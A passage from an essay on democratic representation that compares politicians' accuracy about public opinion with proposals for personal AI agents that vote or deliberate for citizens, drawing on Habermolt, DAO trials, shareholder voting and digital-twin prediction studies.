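| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 44 | 47 |

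On every question, the politicians overestimated how conservative their districts were. Both Democrats and Republicans did this, but Republicans overestimated by more. The estimates still roughly tracked which districts were more liberal than others, even though they placed almost every district too far to the right.

Weissberg's more hopeful view of Congress as a whole depends on members' errors offsetting one another. When members share a misperception, their errors do not cancel out, and the legislature as a whole also represents the public less accurately. Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians hear from an unrepresentative group. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39 per cent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office to express an opinion.

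Evidence from other countries is similar but offers a fairer test of politicians, because it compares them with ordinary people. For *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland in 2018 and 2019. An interviewer stayed in the room so that the politicians could not pass the task to their staff. In Belgium, Canada and Germany, 488 of the politicians and 6,653 citizens estimated national or regional support for eight prominent policies.

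The average politician misjudged which side the majority took on 2.3 of the eight policies, or 29 per cent. The average citizen got 2.7 wrong, and coin tosses would get four wrong on average. Close calls explain only some of these mistakes, since 70 per cent of them concerned policies on which at least six in ten people took the same side. When estimating the exact percentage in favour, politicians missed by 17.6 points on average and citizens by 20.9. Random guesses between 0 and 100 would have missed by about 30. Politicians were no better at estimating support among their own party's voters, missing by about 20 points.

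*How accurate are politicians' estimations of public opinion?*, a summary by POLPOP, the project that ran these surveys, adds that politicians often wrongly assume voters agree with them. They also overestimate how right-wing the public is on cultural and economic questions, though not necessarily on immigration. The habits of American conservatives alone can't easily explain a pattern that appears under such different party systems.

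Surveys of this kind probably make politicians look somewhat less accurate than they are. In their daily work, politicians think about particular groups of constituents and seldom about percentages. When 788 municipal politicians in Canada placed twenty tokens along a left-right scale to show the distribution of their residents' views, they overestimated residents' conservatism by less than half as much as when they gave a single number. Their single-number estimates were also more accurate after they had placed the tokens, which suggests that some of the error in quick surveys comes from lack of thought.

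Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether legislators act on information about their constituents' opinions. In New Mexico in 2008, they surveyed 10,690 residents about spending proposals that the governor had put to a special session of the legislature, and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinion. At least on that issue, then, legislators differed from voters partly because they didn't know what voters thought, rather than because they had refined voters' views as Madison hoped, and an ordinary poll reduced the difference. AI representatives therefore have to do better than a politician who has seen a good poll.

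Politicians do not always follow public opinion. Broockman and Skovron cite a count of US House votes between 2008 and 2016 on questions that were also included in a large public survey. Democratic members voted with the majority of their constituents 69 per cent of the time and Republicans 52 per cent. These figures do not distinguish members who misjudged their districts from members who knowingly voted against them.

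### What changes when constituencies grow

The evidence that these errors come from the size of modern constituencies is weak. Most state legislative districts in the United States are far smaller than a country or a Belgian region, yet Walgrave and colleagues point out that another recent study of US legislators found an average error of 18 points, almost the same as in their own study. Broockman and Skovron found the rightward bias both in states with full-time, well-staffed legislatures and in states with part-time ones. In Canada, where municipal politicians represent towns of as few as nine thousand people, about 30 per cent of these politicians place the average resident on the wrong side of the political centre. These comparisons use different questions and methods, so they cannot rule out an effect of size, but they give no sign that a politician with a tenth as many constituents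 knows their opinions much better.

Size has clearer effects on contact. Every American state elects two senators, although California has almost seventy times as many people as Wyoming. In *Sizing Up the Senate* (1999), Frances Lee and Bruce Oppenheimer found that people in small states have more contact with their senators and think better of them. In 2007, Denmark merged most of its municipalities into larger ones and left some unchanged, which created something closer to an experiment. David Dreyer Lassen and Søren Serritzlew compared the two groups and found that the mergers made citizens less confident that they could understand and take part in local politics.

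Arithmetic helps to explain why size can matter for contact and hardly at all for agreement. Suppose a representative knows exactly what the majority in the constituency wants and always votes for it. If the constituency divides 60 to 40, the representative still votes against the wishes of 40 per cent of the people in it. Now suppose that a country divides evenly on some question and that constituencies of *m* people form at random. The average share of people on their own constituency's winning side is approximately

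1/2 + 1/√(2π*m*)

for all but the smallest constituencies. With one person per representative, the share is of course 100 per cent. With five it is already down to 69 per cent, and with a hundred to 54. It is 50.2 per cent with 37,000 people and 50.05 per cent with 761,000, so two centuries of growth in House districts would have cost less than a fifth of a percentage point. Real neighbours resemble one another more than random strangers do, which makes real majorities larger and slows the decline. Still, most of this loss occurs as soon as a few dozen people have to share a representative. Adding 257 seats to the House would barely reduce it, whereas an accurate representative for each person would remove it.

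A representative's time per constituent shrinks in proportion as the constituency grows. A member who can give each person an hour a year would have only three minutes for each in a district twenty times as large.

### Why a sample of a thousand can describe a country

Knowledge of the whole group suffers much less in a large population, because population size barely affects the precision of a random sample. It affects precision only through a correction factor, √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)), where *N* is the number of people in the population and *n* is the number in the sample. This factor is noticeably below 1 only when the sample is a substantial part of the population. The table below compares three places, assuming that each has a legislature of the size recommended by the cube-root rule and that opinion divides evenly. The margin of error is the number of percentage points from the true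 figure within which 95 per cent of samples would fall.

| Population | People per seat | Chance of being in a sample of 1,000 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 460 | 1 in 10 | 2.94 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.10 |
| 100 million | 215,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3.10 |

Between the second row and the third, each person's chance of having a say falls by a factor of a hundred, but the estimate of average opinion remains just as accurate. Growth therefore harms individual fidelity far more than collective fidelity. The average error of such a sample would be about 1.3 points, compared with 17.6 for the politicians whom Walgrave and colleagues interviewed. This comparison slightly favors surveys, because most of the surveys used to judge the politicians' accuracy filled quotas online instead of drawing people at random, so some of the measured error may come from those surveys.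 The politicians' errors remained substantial when Walgrave and colleagues repeated their analysis with generous allowances for sampling uncertainty.

Samples are much worse at detecting rare opinions and circumstances than common ones. If one person in a thousand has a particular objection to a policy, the chance that a random sample of a thousand includes none of them is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37 per cent. This is true in a country of any size, but a sample that misses the objectors overlooks a thousand people in a population of a million and a hundred thousand in a population of a hundred million. Even objectors who are in the sample may have no chance to mention their objection unless the poll asks about it.

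Citizens' assemblies let people raise such points, but they have far fewer members. An assembly of a hundred would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if it were a perfect random sample. It never is, because most people decline the invitation, so organisers usually draw lots twice. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, they invited about 30,000 households at random. Fewer than 2,000 people volunteered, and from these a computer picked 110 who together matched the population in characteristics such as age, education, region and level of concern about climate change. This matching corrects for known differences, such as a surplus of graduates among the volunteers, but not for whatever makes someone willing to spend several weekends discussing public policy, which may also affect their opinions.

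### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin, who developed a form of opinion poll in which a random sample deliberates before answering, argues that attempts to achieve any two of three democratic goals tend to undermine the third. The goals are mass participation, political equality (everyone's views count equally) and deliberation (people weigh the arguments before they decide).

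Elections do well on participation and equality, since almost every adult may vote and each vote counts once, but they do little for deliberation. One vote among hundreds of thousands almost never decides the result, so voters have little practical reason to study the candidates' plans.

A referendum ballot records each voter's own answer, so individual fidelity is perfect for the people who vote, but only on the question asked. Switzerland holds national votes on up to four days a year and decides more questions by referendum than any other country, but usually fewer than half of its eligible voters take part.

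Citizens' assemblies secure deliberation and aim for equality by giving everyone a similar chance of an invitation, but they give up mass participation. Climate Assembly UK included about one British adult in half a million. Unlike a poll, an assembly measures what the public might think after several weekends of evidence and discussion. If its conclusions differ from current opinion, the difference alone doesn't show whether the sample was poor or the members learned something.

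Open meetings combine participation with deliberation but usually lose equality, because the people who attend and speak are not typical. The Vermont town meetings that Dahl described are a mild example, since about a third of those present spoke.

Institutions can also work in sequence. In 2016 and 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair spent five weekends considering the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and 64 per cent of the members who voted favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. Parliament then called a referendum, and in May 2018 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the ban. The results were close, although the questions differed. Over two million people voted in the referendum, but only the 99 had spent five weekends on the evidence, and voters who supported the change on one condition could not record that condition on the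 ballot.

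## How an AI agent speaks for its user, and why this might loosen the trade-off

If representatives lose accuracy because too many people share them, one remedy is to give each person their own. César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, proposed this at the TED conference in 2018 and called it augmented democracy. In *A bold idea to replace politicians* (2018), he starts with low election turnout and considers having citizens vote on bills themselves, but calls this naive because there are too many. In 2015 and 2016, the US Congress considered more than 9,000 bills. A citizen who voted on all of them would face more than eighty a week, which would take about fourteen hours at ten minutes each.

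Hidalgo argued that faster communication doesn't help with this, because people have far too little attention to use all the ways they could vote. *Augmented Democracy*, his set of answers to questions about the talk, gives two examples of online voting that drew few people. Madrid let its residents decide how to spend €30 million, but only a few proposals got more than a few dozen votes. Chile's Senador Virtual has invited citizens to vote on Senate bills for more than a decade, but each bill attracts only a few thousand votes.

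He proposed a software agent, or digital twin, that predicts how its user would vote on each bill. It would learn from questionnaires and, if the user agreed, from reading habits, purchases and social media. Users would pick the prediction algorithm from an open market, correct the agent when it got a vote wrong, and decide whether it should act alone or ask them first. A country could then have as many senators as citizens.

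### The case against bundles

Hidalgo complains that politicians are "packages". A vote for a party supports hundreds of positions at once, including many that the voter would reject individually.

A simple model gives an idea of the loss. Suppose that two parties take opposite sides on *k* yes-or-no questions, and that a voter's opinion on each is equally likely to match either party, whatever she thinks about the others. If she votes for the party closer to her, she agrees with it on average on a share of about

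1/2 + 1/√(2π*k*)

of the questions. That is 63 per cent with ten questions and 54 per cent with a hundred. The formula is the same one that gave the share of people on the winning side in a constituency of *m* people, because in both cases one choice has to stand for many. Adding parties helps slowly. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers, and eight parties can offer at most eight of them. Real voters do better than this because their opinions cluster and parties form around the clusters.

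Gudiño-Rosero, Hidalgo and others measured which policy preferences bundles miss, using an online experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Participants saw pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and picked the one they preferred. The data contain 8,719 choices by 267 people among 67 proposals. A "bundle rule" predicted that left-wing participants would always favour Lula's proposals and conservatives Bolsonaro's. The researchers also trained six language models on the choices of half the participants, then used them to predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political orientation.

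The bundle rule was right 71 per cent of the time when predicting which of Lula's proposals left-wing participants would pick over others, while every model was right at least 80 per cent of the time. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons of this kind. They also correctly predicted between 65 and 77 per cent of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, for which the rule makes no prediction. Party labels therefore miss preferences that even a rough prediction can recover. However, the models had no access to earlier choices made by the people they were predicting, so the experiment tested a citizen simulation and provides little evidence of how well an agent would do after learning from its own user.

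Hidalgo thinks voters could shift gradually from parties to agents. If every agent copied the vote of its user's member of Congress, he points out, the result would be the same as today's system. Users could then let their agents vote differently from the member on one issue, or on most of them. He wanted such systems to start in universities, libraries and charities, with no official force.

### From prediction to conversation

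In 2018, Hidalgo wrote that voice assistants were far from able to represent anyone. Language models have since removed some of the obstacles he had in mind, because they can read a bill and ask a person about it in ordinary language.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders based their idea of a political proxy on such conversations in an AI Frontiers essay of October 2025. Their proxy would vote without consulting its user if her past answers made her position clear, and ask her otherwise. It could also show her its guess at her answer to a new question, so that she learns how reliable it is and it learns how often to check with her. At first it would only help her through a longer ballot. Later, and "far more speculatively" in their words, it could vote for her, and in the most radical version millions of proxies would debate and pass laws in a single legislature.

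In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed "personal governance agents" for online organisations. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* describes these as private language models trained on a person's writing. Like Hidalgo, Buterin starts from the shortage of attention, since members of these organisations may face thousands of proposals. Members can delegate their votes to another person, but he objects that they then have no further influence and that power becomes concentrated among a few people. He wants AI to assist members and rejects the idea of AI governing them.

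An agent could also pass on more than a vote. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, imagines a state law that phases out petrol cars. Each citizen's agent would receive a forecast of the law's cost to that household and its effect on local air quality. Legislators could then learn on what conditions people would accept the law, such as the nurse's bus stop. They can't learn this from an election or an ordinary poll.

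### One user's path through Habermolt

In 2026, Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built a working version called Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, they criticize schemes from augmented democracy onward for giving people no way to correct how software represented them. This is unfair to Hidalgo, whose users could correct their agents and withdraw their data, but it does apply to the Brazilian experiment, whose participants had no agent to correct.

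One question on Habermolt was whether to ban social media for children under 15. Suppose the nurse has a thirteen-year-old son. She opens an account and begins by chatting with her agent. The prompt, or standing instructions, instructs the language model to chat casually in short messages, ask one question at a time, and note anything meaningful she says about her values. The agent's choice of questions already affects the result. Low and Duys point out that a parent will lean towards a ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, and against it if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

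The agent stores what it learns in a profile, a single free-text document that it uses in every deliberation. It also decides what to leave out. For example, the nurse may mention that her son uses one of the apps in question to talk to his father, who works abroad. If the agent doesn't record this, it can't take it into account in anything it writes later.

She then sets a "heartbeat", which is how often the agent looks for open deliberations. Each time, it joins those for which it judges her profile sufficient to represent her, including some she may never have heard of. If she cares about a particular question, she can instead send the agent to it, and the agent will first interview her in depth on that topic. Much therefore depends on whether a language model can detect when it has too little information about someone, which both the Collective Intelligence Project and Low and Duys list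 as an unsolved problem.

When the agent joins the deliberation on social media by itself, it writes an opinion of two to four sentences based only on its user's profile. The first sentence states her position and the second gives her best reason. The prompt printed by Low and colleagues forbids words such as "however" and presenting both sides, because the agent speaks for one person. If the profile doesn't make her position clear, the agent should write that she has no clear position. These rules discourage the bland balance typical of language models, but they also make it hard to express doubt. A mother who is torn about the ban may come across as a firm supporter.

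The agents then look for a position the group can share. Each agent can read all the opinions and may propose a candidate statement of one to three sentences if something important seems to be missing. Every agent then ranks all the candidates according to its own user's profile and opinion. Habermolt picks the winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the candidates in pairs. A statement wins if a majority of agents rank it above each of the others. If majorities form a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the rule compares the strength of the chains of victories between them.

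Users and agents can arrive at any time, so there are no rounds. When someone adds a candidate, the software places it in the middle of every existing ranking and then recalculates the winner. If the nurse's agent had ranked four statements, the fifth would enter between her second and third choices and stay there until her agent moved it at a later heartbeat.

Once a week, Habermolt emails her one thing that the agent did in her name. Another language model chooses it by comparing each action she has not yet reviewed against her profile and estimating the risk that the action misrepresents her. From the email she can open the opinion, edit it, ask the agent to rewrite it, or withdraw it. The comparison can catch an opinion that contradicts the profile, but not one that repeats a mistake in it. For example, if the profile omits her son's calls to his father, the comparison cannot detect that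 an opinion ignores them.

The whole process can take her less time than one public hearing. When Low and colleagues wrote their report, Habermolt had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions, or about 15 opinions per agent.

### Where people have tried or proposed such agents

The largest trials so far have taken place in decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. These are online groups, usually built around a cryptocurrency, whose members vote with tokens. In September 2024 the Arbitrum DAO lent seven million voting tokens from its treasury for a year to Event Horizon, a project meant to get more people to vote. Shreves reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* that the project aimed for 2,625 participants but attracted 10 to 15 voters per proposal. It then turned to AI agents, which cast 80 to 90 votes per proposal. At the peak,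 more than 200 agents ran on its platform.

Some members thought Event Horizon had exceeded its mandate. In the forum thread *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, one delegate called agent voting "totally different from what we approved" and voted to cut the loan to 100,000 tokens. In the same thread, Event Horizon supported the proposal as a transition to a larger programme of AI governance. The loan expired around September 2025 and the DAO did not renew it. Shreves concludes that organisations paying for such tools should specify human participation as the goal. The case also shows how easily one can overstate scale, since ninety votes by agents represent ninety people only if each agent speaks for someone who knows about this and agrees to it.

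Shareholder voting is a more conventional setting. Many people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers cast the votes. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street now let some investors choose how to vote, but mostly from a short menu of ready-made policies, such as one that favours environmental goals. These investors get a choice of several bundles of positions instead of just one. Only 2 per cent of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot.

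*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an agent instead. For example, an investor might generally support climate measures but make exceptions for the industry she works in, a combination that no menu is likely to contain. The agent would estimate the probability π*ᵢ* that investor *i* supports a proposal. Her share of the votes, *vᵢ*, is her investment divided by the total invested, and the fund's estimated support is the sum of *vᵢ* × π*ᵢ* over all investors.

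The fund could also round each probability to a yes or a no before adding them up, which can reverse the result. Suppose three investors own 45, 35 and 20 per cent of a fund and their agents estimate support at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. Weighted by ownership, total support is 0.405 + 0.14 + 0.08, or 62.5 per cent. After rounding, only the first investor counts as a yes, and support is 45 per cent. If the fund then cast all its votes with the majority, it would vote yes without rounding and no with rounding.

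Fulay and colleagues present this as a plan for research. They think shareholder voting is a good place to test AI representatives because it has many proposals, few options for each, and real votes to check the predictions against. Votes in proportion to money are a poor model of democracy, but that doesn't affect whether an agent can predict its user.

Schneier and Sanders do not name any legislature, council or election authority that accepts votes or formal submissions from personal AI agents. Habermolt's output is not binding either. The existing trials can therefore show whether the technology works, but they show less about how people would behave if their agents' votes could raise their taxes.

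### The argument in six premises

Low and colleagues hold that agents of this kind loosen the trade-off between scale and fidelity. Their case, and that of Hidalgo and the others, depends on six premises:

1. Representation loses accuracy because attention is scarce.
2. One agent per person ends the sharing of a representative.
3. The agent can learn the person's views well enough.
4. Combining the agents' positions preserves those views.
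5. The person can correct the agent.
6. Participation through an agent gives up nothing else that matters.

If all six premises hold, a group can include more people in more decisions without representing each of them less accurately. Habermolt's results raise doubts about three of the premises. Low and colleagues found that opinions written without a fresh interview were more alike, that the statements most acceptable to the agents contained few specifics, and that more than nine in ten users never revised an opinion. The first two premises concern the source of the problem, and it makes sense to ask how good the agents are only after settling them.

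### Is scarce attention the cause?

The experiment in New Mexico, where legislators who received a poll of their districts voted more in line with it, suggests that a lack of information does cause some of the loss. An agent would supply such information on every question, and it would save the voter's time as well. If a ballot has *d* questions and each takes *r* minutes to study, voting in person takes *d* × *r* minutes. With an agent, the time is roughly

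*s* + *q* × *d* × *r*

where *s* is the time spent on the first interview and *q* is the share of questions on which the agent asks for instructions. A twenty-minute interview and an agent that asks about one question in twenty would cut the 50 hours for a ballot of three hundred ten-minute questions to just under three hours. If it asks about half of them, she needs more than 25.

The saving therefore depends mostly on how often the agent guesses. Fulay and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time investors spend teaching an agent and its accuracy. So attention remains scarce, but a minute of it may inform more votes, because one answer can apply to many related questions. A voter who reads up on one ballot item usually has to start again with the next.

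Low participation is weaker evidence for the first premise than Hidalgo suggests. Choosing a voting policy from Vanguard's menu takes far less time than studying company proposals, and 98 per cent of eligible investors still did not do it. People may stay away because they expect their vote to change nothing, which is sensible if they own a tiny fraction of a company or vote on bills in a system with no official force. An agent reduces the effort of voting but does not make the vote more likely to matter. It does help that the user only has to care enough to set the agent up once, rather than to vote every time. But she also has to care enough to check it, and Low and Duys found it hard to get people to care that much when the outcome had no consequences.

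Representatives also depart from their constituents' views for reasons unrelated to attention. A member of Congress may know exactly what the district wants and still vote with the party or its donors. Hidalgo regards this as a weakness of having representatives at all, because anyone who wants to capture a democracy can concentrate on a few hundred people. A personal agent has no career to protect, but the company that supplies it has its own interests. If millions of agents run on one company's model, that company becomes an even more attractive target for capture than a legislature.

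To reduce the risk, Hidalgo proposes designing the system like email, which works across many providers, and letting users keep their own data and switch algorithms. He admits that such systems are harder to update. Gudiño-Rosero also relies on competition between suppliers, but warns that commercial, venture-funded and state-backed models are all open to manipulation.

### Does one agent each end the sharing?

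The second premise is true in the sense that the nurse's agent can vote without regard to anyone else's opinions. Whether she gains from this depends on how divided people are. Suppose a share *p* of a constituency is on the majority side of a yes-or-no question, and a shared representative knows which side that is and votes with it. The representative then has probability *p* of voting as a randomly chosen constituent would. A personal agent that is right about its user with probability *a* does better only if *a* is greater than *p*. An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time does better than the representative if opinion divides 60 to 40, but worse if it divides 90 to 10. Real politicians often misjudge the majority, so in practice an agent can do better with somewhat less accuracy than this.

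The average also doesn't show whose votes are cast wrongly. In the 90 to 10 case, the shared representative votes against everyone in the minority, while agents that were equally accurate for all would vote correctly for eight in ten minority members. Schneier and Sanders see this as the most optimistic reason to build such proxies, because people who are outnumbered in every district may go unrepresented for decades.

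Accurate votes do not give everyone the outcome they want. If a town of a thousand people divides 60 to 40 over the flats and every agent votes as its user would, 400 residents still get a decision they oppose. Agents can give each resident a separate representative, but the town still has one council and one car park. The minority gains an accurate count of its votes and a record of its reasons.

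The nurse and the retired teacher have separate profiles, but their agents may use the same language model to interview them, choose what to record and fill the gaps. Low and Duys warn that an agent comes to reflect the firm that built the model unless its user corrects it. On questions the profiles don't cover, the two neighbours would then share a representative again without knowing it.

### Agendas, bargains and compromises

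In a legislature, someone decides which questions come to a vote, and members trade concessions until they have a text that can pass. Both the agenda and the bargaining limit how closely any law can match what a particular person wants, however well her representative knows her.

Even a perfect agent is of little use if the ballot leaves out the choice its user wants. If the council asks only whether to build two hundred flats or none, the nurse's agent can't express her condition about the bus stop, just as she couldn't in a referendum. In Hidalgo's first version, agents would vote on bills written by ordinary politicians, who would keep control of the agenda. He imagines that algorithms might later draft laws to win a chosen level of support. Habermolt opens the agenda further by letting agents start deliberations as well as propose statements. But a town has time to carry out only a few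 of the ideas that thousands of agents might suggest, so somebody must choose among them.

Bargaining poses a more awkward problem, because it gives bundles a use that Hidalgo overlooks. Suppose three neighbourhoods of equal size each want a different project. Each project would make its own neighbourhood better off by 5 and each of the other two worse off by 2. If agents vote on each project separately and follow their users' wishes exactly, every project loses two to one and nobody gains anything. If a politician from each neighbourhood agrees to support all three projects, each neighbourhood gains 5 from its own project and loses 4 from the other two, for a net gain of 1. Voting separately makes each vote more accurate but leaves every neighbourhood worse off than the package would.

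Bundles can also benefit a few people at the expense of the rest. If each project cost the other neighbourhoods 3 instead of 2, the same deal would leave all three worse off, and voting on each project separately would protect them. The example therefore doesn't justify party programmes as they are, but it does show that agents would need to know how much their users care about each question, as well as which side they are on, to find good deals and refuse bad ones. A yes-or-no prediction leaves out how much users care, and Habermolt's rankings record only the order of their preferences.

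Hidalgo answers the worry about compromise by saying that a bill with 30 per cent in favour, 25 per cent against and 45 per cent abstaining would go back for rewriting until enough people supported it. This allows compromise within a bill but not trades between bills. Schneier and Sanders imagine a legislature of proxies that would debate as well as vote, which could in principle make such trades.

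Such proxies would need permission to make concessions. The nurse might be willing to give up some parking spaces to keep the bus stop, but her agent would have to guess this unless she told it. She would also have to stand by the result. A politician who breaks a deal loses the trust of colleagues, which gives politicians a reason to keep their promises. On Habermolt, any user can edit an opinion or a ranking at any time, and the software recalculates the outcome at once. This protects the nurse if her agent has misunderstood her, but it also means that her neighbours cannot rely on any concession the agent makes.

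## How closely agents match the people they speak for

The third premise is that an agent can learn a person's views well enough to vote or bargain for them. Researchers test this by asking people a set of questions, giving a language model some information about each person, and checking whether it can predict the answers it has not seen. These tests measure whether an agent makes the choices its user would make, but not whether a group of agents reaches the outcome their users would have reached. Published scores range from about 0.2 to almost 0.9, partly because researchers score the match in different ways.

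### Four ways to score a match

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which the agent gives its user's answer. For answers on a numerical scale, researchers usually give partial credit:

1 − |agent's answer − user's answer| / length of the scale

If the nurse answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her agent answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. An agent can easily score high without any information about the people it speaks for. If nine in ten residents want to keep the town library open, an agent that answers yes for everybody agrees with 90 per cent of them. If people's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 100, an agent that always answers 50 scores 0.75 on average.

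People also contradict themselves, so some researchers repeat the questions after a couple of weeks and divide the agent's agreement with the person by the person's consistency. If an agent agrees with its user on 68 per cent of questions and she agrees with her earlier self on 80 per cent, the relative score is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. Her consistency is a useful benchmark, but an agent can exceed it. Suppose she gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten. Two of her answers then match 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), while an agent that always gives her usual answer matches her 90 per cent of the time.

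Correlation across people measures whether agents capture the differences between their users. It is high if the users who support a policy most strongly also have the agents that support it most strongly. Agents that give the same answer for everyone get no credit. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how correlation differs from agreement. Two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Agents that know only their backgrounds answer 3 for both, so each is off by one point. Better-informed agents might answer 3 and 5, which are still off by one point each but correctly show which person feels less in control.

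*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes correlations across people, which capture differences between them, from correlations across one person's answers, which capture the pattern of those answers. Confusing the two can make agents look much more accurate than they are. If most people rate themselves as more agreeable than anxious, an agent that gives everybody this pattern will correlate well with each of them, even though it captures no differences between them.

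The last measure is the gain over a simple guess, for example from the user's party or age, or from the most popular answer. If *a* is the agent's agreement, *b* is the simple guess's and *c* is the person's own consistency, the agent has closed a share

(*a* − *b*) / (*c* − *b*)

of the gap. Suppose the simple guess is right 65 per cent of the time. The agent that scored 0.85 relative to its user's consistency has then closed only (0.68 − 0.65) / (0.80 − 0.65), or 20 per cent, of the gap. This measure matters most for the case for personal agents, because a shared representative who knows what the majority thinks can already give the most popular answer.

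### From party labels to long interviews

The Brazilian experiment by Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo was an early test of this kind. The best of the six models, LLaMA-2, predicted 76.7 per cent of choices correctly, and three others got about 70 per cent right. Participants always chose between two proposals, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The comparison with party bundles showed that LLaMA-2's predictions also reflected more than party loyalty. But some predictions depended on which proposal came first, and in some cases a model gave consistent answers less than 70 per cent of the time. All six models are now several generations old, and they had little more information about the participants than a census form would show.

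*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 1,052 American adults. In the summer of 2024, each spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life, work and politics. They then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers first built simulations of these people with GPT-4o and have since redone the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a current model.

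The table shows how closely the simulations matched people's answers to 150 survey questions. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview and withheld each person's answer to the question being predicted. The last column shows how much of the gap each method closed between the accuracy of guessing the most popular answer and the consistency of the person's own answers.

| Source of the answers | Agreement (%) | Relative to retest | Gap closed (%) |
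|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0 | 0.44 | – |
| Most popular answer | 59.3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Model with demographics | 60.4 | 0.76 | 5 |
| Model with a self-written paragraph | 59.7 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Model with other survey answers | 69.3 | 0.87 | 50 |
| Model with the interview | 69.4 | 0.87 | 50 |
| Model with interview and survey | 72.8 | 0.92 | 67 |
| The person two weeks later | 79.5 | 1.00 | 100 |

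The model given demographics scored 0.76 relative to retest, but almost all of that score came from giving popular answers. The paragraph that people wrote about themselves was no more useful, which counts against building an agent from a short biography. With both the interview and the survey, a personal agent would agree with its user on 73 per cent of these questions, compared with 59 per cent for a shared representative who knew the most popular answer to each. On this evidence, giving each person an agent does end the need to share a representative, but only if the agent has hours of material about its user.

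The simulations did worse on politics than on facts about people's lives. Given only the interview, they agreed with people on 80 per cent of questions about facts and behaviour, while people agreed with themselves on 85 per cent. On political attitudes and votes, the figures were 67 and 78 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.28 for the simulations on political questions, half the 0.56 for the people themselves.

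The interview transcripts help to explain this. They stated or implied the answer to 70 per cent of the factual questions but only 26 per cent of the political ones, and they stated it outright for just 2 per cent of the political questions. The model had to infer the rest. For example, one participant called herself very liberal in almost all situations, and this counted as a basis for inferring her opinion of the death penalty. Such an inference is close to guessing from a party label.

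In the study, the measured match also depended heavily on whether the correlation was calculated within each person or across people. The interview-based simulations' five personality scores correlated with people's own at 0.83 within each person and 0.56 across people. For the money games, the correlations were 0.48 within each person and 0.11 across people.

Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, after designing the study and collecting the data. The researchers have kept the interviews private to protect the participants, so outsiders can check the scores but cannot rebuild the simulations from the transcripts.

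### A larger test with smaller gains

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a public dataset of 2,058 Americans, who each spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. Models given these answers, called digital twins, scored 72 per cent on questions they had not seen, or 88 per cent relative to the participants' own consistency. The first test did not compare the twins with guesses based on demographics.

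Peng and colleagues made this comparison in 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, hiring by algorithm and the sharing of misinformation. They invited the same people to take part and put the same questions to the twins, which ran on GPT-4.1. The table gives the average results across 164 outcomes.

| What the model knew | Agreement, with partial credit | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
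| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The extra 486 or so answers improved agreement by 0.002, which could easily be chance. The answers did help the twins rank people, but the correlation was only 0.20, about the same as between height and intelligence. The twins did even worse on political questions and on questions with a socially respectable answer, which they tended to give. For instance, they were more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes for other people's healthcare, so an agent with this tendency would represent those people poorly in a vote on taxes.

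Park and colleagues found that rich information about people raised agreement by 12 points, while Peng and colleagues found almost no gain. Newer models probably don't explain the difference. When Peng and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, the digital twins did no better. In the study by Park and colleagues, GPT-4o was less accurate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gained nearly as much from the interview and survey. Scoring explains some of the difference, because partial credit gives a crude guess nearly the same score as a good one.

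The choice of questions probably explains more of the difference. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a general survey from other answers to the same survey and from an interview that covered many of the same topics. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, such as whether someone would share a particular article. The money games in Park and colleagues' study were similarly new, since nobody had said in the interview how they would play. Simulations given the interview and survey predicted people's choices in those games no better than simulations given demographics.

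A German study fits this explanation. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly survey of the same households on work, family, consumption and many other topics. When they tested the twins on 183 other questions from the panel, the best agreement was 0.79, again with partial credit, and the best correlation was 0.59. This correlation is three times as high as in the 19 new studies, although the researchers used models that anyone can download.

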